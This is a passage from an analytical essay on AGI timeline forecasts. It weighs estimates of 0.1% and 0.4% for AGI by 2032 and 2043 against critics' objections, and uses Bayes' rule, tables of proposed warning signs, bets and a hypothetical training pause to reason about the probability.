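Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated these objections. They replied that their steps were general enough to cover many kinds of AI, and that they had adjusted the probabilities for a world on course for AGI. In that world, they expected companies to build chip factories much faster than today, but they also expected higher risks of war and regulation. They invited readers to put in their own numbers and predicted that few would get above 10%. That prediction is weak support for their case because, for the reason Yudkowsky gives in his third point, readers would struggle to get above 10% even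 if the true chance were higher.

They also argued that 0.4% is less extreme than it sounds. If someone rolls a 20-sided die with unknown weights, a sensible first guess for any one face is 5%, even though the die either lands on that face or doesn't. They listed 20 ways for the world to miss transformative AGI and two ways to reach it, which would suggest a starting guess of 9%. They admitted that someone could instead list two ways to miss it and 20 to reach it, which would suggest 91%. The die comparison shows that 50% is not necessarily the neutral starting guess, but it gives no reason to prefer a low one.

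The more serious objection was that the table leaves out routes to AGI. It has five steps for events that could delay AGI and none for events that could hasten it. A critic suggested three events that could hasten it: an international race, a very expensive AGI that makes scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that pays for much more investment. If each has a 5% chance of being enough by itself to bring about AGI, the total probability rises from 0.4% to about 14%. At 1% each, it is still about 3%. Sanders agreed that including such events is very reasonable and gives "much higher numbers". He also accepted that the figure for war might be wrong. Much of that risk came from a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, but Taiwan would matter less if the world had already expanded chip production massively.

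The critic's calculation also has a weakness, because it assumes that a race or a boom would bring transformative AGI by 2043 no matter how far away it would otherwise have been, and a boom can't make up a 50-year delay.

Multiplying the probabilities of each step can still be useful. In a reply to Yudkowsky, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) asked for more evidence that the method usually fails. Yudkowsky had discussed only two examples, and one was Kaufman's own estimate of the chance that people frozen after death will ever be revived, which nobody can check yet. Businesses use the same method to predict how many website visitors will buy something, and it works fairly well, but they can count how many visitors complete each step. Forecasters have no comparable data on how often an obstacle to AGI such as continual learning gets solved.

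### Can a new approach reach AGI in seven years?

Bouchard's argument depends most on her premise that a new approach is extremely unlikely to reach AGI within seven years. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, challenged this in the comments on her October 2025 post. He agrees that LLMs won't become AGI, so the two disagree only about what could come next and how quickly.

Byrnes imagined someone predicting in 2018 that, within seven years, companies would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on an approach to AI that then existed in only a paper or two, researchers would write 40,000 papers about it, and it would pass doctoral exams in every field. He argued that anyone would have called this absurd, but it is roughly what happened with LLMs. A new approach could grow even faster because it would start with far more computing power and better software.

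Bouchard replied that the example doesn't support him, because LLMs had not become AGI after those seven years. Even people who expected them to become AGI usually thought it would take another two to seven years, for a total of nine to 14. She also gave examples of slower progress. By her count, 41 years passed between the invention of backpropagation, the method that trains neural networks, and AlexNet, which showed how well those networks could recognize images. The first mathematical model of a neural network came 73 years before AlphaGo beat a champion at Go.

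She considered the plans of LeCun and Sutton a better comparison. Each published a research plan in 2022. Counting from then, LeCun's 2024 forecast implies at least 12 years, and Sutton's 25% chance of understanding intelligence by 2030 allows eight. Bouchard treats both dates as ambitious goals and thinks the work will probably take longer.

These comparisons are good evidence that seven years would be fast, but they don't show that it is nearly impossible. Much of the 41 years after backpropagation was spent waiting for faster chips and larger datasets, which a new approach would have from the start. Even if Sutton's own estimate of 25% is divided by ten, to allow for optimism and for the gap between understanding intelligence and building it, the remaining 2.5% is 25 times Bouchard's 0.1% ceiling for AGI by any route.

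When the seven years begin also matters. Byrnes pointed out that the right approach may already be years or decades old and still too unimpressive for most people to have noticed. An approach that began in 2022 will be more than ten years old at the end of 2032. The seven-year limit therefore constrains only ideas that researchers had not had by late 2025.

Byrnes's own median for AGI was somewhat later than 2032, and he said he would not have objected if Bouchard had put the chance of AGI by then below 20%, but he did object to 0.1%. Bouchard answered that she had given that figure for AGI overall and had not put a number on the seven-year step. She thought nobody could know whether the right idea already existed.

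### What unpredictability implies

To support her position, Bouchard cited the physicist David Deutsch's argument that the content of new science is unpredictable because predicting a discovery would require making it. She concluded that guessing probabilities for future discoveries is nearly pointless.

If that is right, it counts against her own estimate of 0.1%, which is a very precise claim about when new science will arrive. Someone who doesn't know how long a discovery will take should spread the probability over a wide range of dates, including some early ones. Even inventors can misjudge this badly. Byrnes gives the example of Wilbur Wright, who once thought that powered flight was 50 years away and achieved it with his brother two years later.

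A simple calculation shows what a wide spread implies. Suppose a new approach takes between three and 100 years to reach AGI, and that every doubling of the time within that range is equally probable. The chance that it takes seven years or less is

ln(7/3) / ln(100/3) = 24%

If there is also only a 20% chance that the right approach existed by late 2025, the chance of AGI by this route within seven years is about 5%. Both inputs are guesses, and a pessimist could reasonably choose lower ones. But ignorance alone can't justify an estimate as low as 0.1%, which requires confidence about something, such as a minimum time that every approach must take.

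Ignorance doesn't justify a high probability either. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compare technological forecasting to crossing a foggy forest where boulders block many of the paths. A traveller who has found ten blocked paths can't conclude that there is no way through, because one open path is enough. But a path that looks clear for the first mile may be blocked further on, and the traveller may run out of time. Hassabis's forecast depends partly on breakthroughs that researchers have not yet made, so it is subject to the same uncertainty as Bouchard's.

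### Adding the routes together

Multiplication is the right method when several things must all happen. When any one of several routes would be enough, a forecaster has to add. With two routes, the sum is

P(AGI by 2032) = P(current methods suffice) × P(success by 2032 if they do) + P(they don't) × P(another approach succeeds by 2032)

A strong sceptic might give current methods only a 5% chance of being enough for AGI and, if they are, a 10% chance of getting there by 2032. Multiplying these gives 0.5%, which is already five times Bouchard's ceiling. Adding a 1% chance that another approach succeeds by then brings the total to about 1.5%.

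| Forecaster (invented) | Current methods suffice | Success by 2032 if they do | Another approach by 2032 if they don't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong sceptic | 5% | 10% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Moderate sceptic | 25% | 40% | 5% | 14% |
| Believer | 70% | 80% | 30% | 65% |
| Near-certain believer | 95% | 98% | 40% | 95% |

To stay at 0.1%, someone who sees a 5% chance that current methods are enough for AGI must think that, even if they are, the chance of success by 2032 is at most 2%. They must also give every other approach no chance by then. Being nearly certain that AGI will arrive by 2032 is just as demanding, because the last forecaster in the table has to be almost sure both that current methods are enough and that nothing will delay them past 2032.

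Bouchard's own description of her confidence leads to a similar result. She wrote that she was "upwards of 95%" sure that the chance of AGI was far below 0.1%, which leaves up to a 5% chance that she is wrong. If she is wrong, the chance of AGI by 2032 might be, say, 10%, which would add as much as 0.5 percentage points to the overall probability. A forecaster's final estimate has to include the chance that the argument behind it is wrong.

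### How far new evidence should move each side

Bayes' rule also shows how far a single event should move each side. Someone who puts the probability of AGI by 2032 at 0.1% has odds of 1 to 999. If something happens that is 20 times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2032 as in one where it doesn't, the odds become 20 to 999, or about 2%. That forecaster would still think AGI by 2032 very unlikely, even after raising the estimate about twentyfold.

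Such an event may already have happened. In October 2025 Bouchard suggested tests that she expected LLMs to fail, including playing a video game they had never seen and making a new scientific discovery. She also said that significant improvement in the areas where AI was weak would be a reason to think AGI was closer. AI has since learned small unfamiliar games quickly and proved famous conjectures. She could fairly reply that both are well-specified tasks that AI could master without being close to AGI. But if these results are at all more probable when AGI is near, the 0.1% figure should rise. If they are three times as probable, it should rise only to about 0.3%.

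The same calculation applies to someone who is 80% confident that AGI will arrive by 2032, which is odds of 4 to 1. Suppose no Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists by the end of 2028, and that this outcome is nine times as likely if AGI won't arrive by 2032 as it is if AGI will. The odds become 4 to 9, and the person's confidence falls to about 31%.

The factor of nine applies to someone who expects AI researchers in 2027 and AGI soon afterwards. Someone else might also be 80% confident of AGI by 2032 but expect both in 2031. For that person, the lack of an AI researcher in 2028 might be only twice as probable if AGI isn't coming by 2032 as if it is, and their confidence would fall only to 67%. Forecasters should therefore write down how probable they consider each result before they see it, because it is easy to decide afterwards that they had expected it all along.

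A sign can also be much stronger evidence when it appears than when it doesn't. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a convincing demonstration of learning on the job by the end of 2028 if AGI will arrive by 2032, and a 5% chance if it won't. Someone who starts at 50% on AGI by 2032 should move to 91% if the demonstration happens and to 34% if it doesn't.

### Signs to watch

The most useful signs are those on which the two sides expect different results. If AI proved another famous theorem now, few people would change their minds, because most sceptics already accept that AI is good at mathematics. The signs below concern abilities that are still in dispute. The exact thresholds are matters of judgement, but each sign has a date and a result that outsiders could check if companies allowed it.

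| Subject | Would favour AGI by 2032 | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning on the job | By the end of 2028, an agent with six months' experience of a job clearly outperforms a fresh copy that has read the same files | At the end of 2029, repeated trials still find no clear advantage |
| Open-ended research | By the end of 2027, expert reviewers rate papers by AI working alone about as highly as papers by professional researchers | At the end of 2028, reviewers still reject nearly all of them |
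| Office work | By the end of 2027, a model meets the standard that Epoch AI expects of its own staff | At the end of 2029, no model does |
| Reliability | By the end of 2028, OpenAI's agents complete ten-hour research tasks 80% of the time | At the end of 2028, they reach 80% only on tasks of less than an hour |
| Autonomous research | By the end of 2028, outside assessors confirm that an AI company could do without its human researchers | At the end of 2028, people still choose most of the important experiments |
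| Pace of progress | By the end of 2027, METR finds progress at three times the earlier pace or more | By the end of 2028, the pace has returned to about 1x without a deliberate slowdown |

Trends in reliability could clearly separate the two views. OpenAI's figures suggest that its agents now complete 17-minute tasks 80% of the time. If that task length keeps doubling about every 18 months, as the same rough figures imply, it will reach about 46 minutes by the end of 2028. If it starts doubling every five months, as the length of tasks they complete 50% of the time has done, it will reach about ten hours by then. A result near either number would be hard to reconcile with the other view.

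Learning on the job is probably the most important sign, because it is the ability with the least evidence so far. Comparing an experienced agent with a fresh copy could easily give a false positive, for example if the experienced agent had better notes or the company had quietly updated the model. A convincing trial would cover several kinds of job and include new human employees for comparison.

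Signs can also overlap. A company with an excellent AI researcher would probably report faster progress too, so the two results would partly repeat the same evidence. Multiplying the odds by 20 for each would treat them as independent and make the final probability too high, just as treating related steps as independent makes it too low.

### Bets and investment

Bets give people a reason to state their real beliefs. Someone who puts the probability of AGI by 2032 at 0.1% should gladly accept $100 now in return for a promise to pay $10,000 if it arrives by then, since the expected cost of the promise is only $10. Few people offer such bets. One reader commenting on a 2025 post that argued there would be no AGI by 2030 offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines, and suggested betting on consequences such as unemployment, economic growth or energy use.

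Those consequences could come years after AGI itself, so a believer might be right about the date and still lose the bet. A bet on AGI also needs a judge to decide whether a system qualifies. And a believer may expect money to be worth much less after AGI, which makes a payment in 2032 unattractive even if they are sure of winning.

Bets on nearer-term signs of AGI avoid most of these problems because they settle within two or three years, while money still matters. One critic of the 0.4% estimate lost a bet about self-driving taxis. In 2017, the critic's median forecast was that the public would be able to hail them in ten to 20 American cities by mid-2023, but the actual number was at most one.

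Sanders once argued that companies were investing too little in AI to be expecting transformative AGI soon. By his calculation, a 10% chance of capturing 10% of the gains from doubling the world economy for ten years would be worth about $10 trillion, and investment was far below that. If low investment was evidence against AGI arriving soon, the more than $3 trillion that five technology companies have since committed should count as evidence for it. But the evidence is modest, because data centres could also pay for themselves by running useful AI that falls well short of AGI.

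### How a deliberate slowdown would spoil the test

Most of the signs against AGI by 2032 are things failing to happen by a certain date, which is informative only if companies keep trying to make them happen. Suppose governments agreed in 2027 to stop the training of more capable models for two years. There would then probably be no Superhuman AI Researcher at the end of 2028, whether or not the technical obstacles were serious. If that absence were only 1.1 times as probable in a world without AGI by 2032 as in a world with it, someone who was 80% confident of AGI by 2032 should become 78% confident. Without a pause, the same absence would have lowered their confidence to 31%.

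A sceptic could therefore be right about the date for the wrong reason. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for this. They put the chance of avoiding both regulatory delays and delays caused by AI itself at 63%, which leaves a 37% chance that such delays stop a project that would otherwise have succeeded. Lifland and colleagues leave deliberate slowdowns out of their forecast, so the gap between the two numbers reflects a difference in what they cover as well as a disagreement about technology.

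A pause could even be weak evidence that AGI was close. Governments are more likely to agree to one if AI appears to be nearing a dangerous level, so if the world pauses in 2027, the technology may have been advancing quickly.

Forecasters can prepare for a possible slowdown by giving two probabilities. Someone might put AGI by 2032 at 60% without a slowdown and 20% with one, and give a slowdown a 30% chance. The overall forecast is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%. If a slowdown happens, the overall forecast should fall to 20%, but the 60% can stay the same because the forecaster has learned nothing new about the technology. People who bet on these signs should also agree in advance whether a slowdown cancels the bet.

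Some tests would still work during a pause. Researchers could keep existing models in the same jobs for six months and see whether they improved, or ask expert reviewers to judge papers the models wrote. Good results would be at least as impressive as they would be without a pause, because the models would have achieved them without larger training runs. If the models did poorly, the results would be harder to interpret, since nobody would know what the next model could have done. A delay of a few weeks, like the one to Anthropic's next pretraining run, would barely affect any of the dates in the table.
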